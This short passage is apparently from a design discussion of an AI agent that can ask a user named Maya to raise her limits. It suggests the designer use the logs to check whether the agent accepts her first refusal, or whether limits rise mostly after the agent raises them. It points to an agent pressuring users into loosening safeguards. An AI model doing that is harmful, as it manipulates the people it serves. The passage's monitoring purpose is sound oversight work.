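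Being able to refuse easily protects Maya even when the other safeguards fail, as long as the agent accepts her first refusal. The designer can check the logs to see whether it does. If users' limits nearly always go up, and mostly after the agent brings them up, the designer should compare them with the limits of users the agent never asked.
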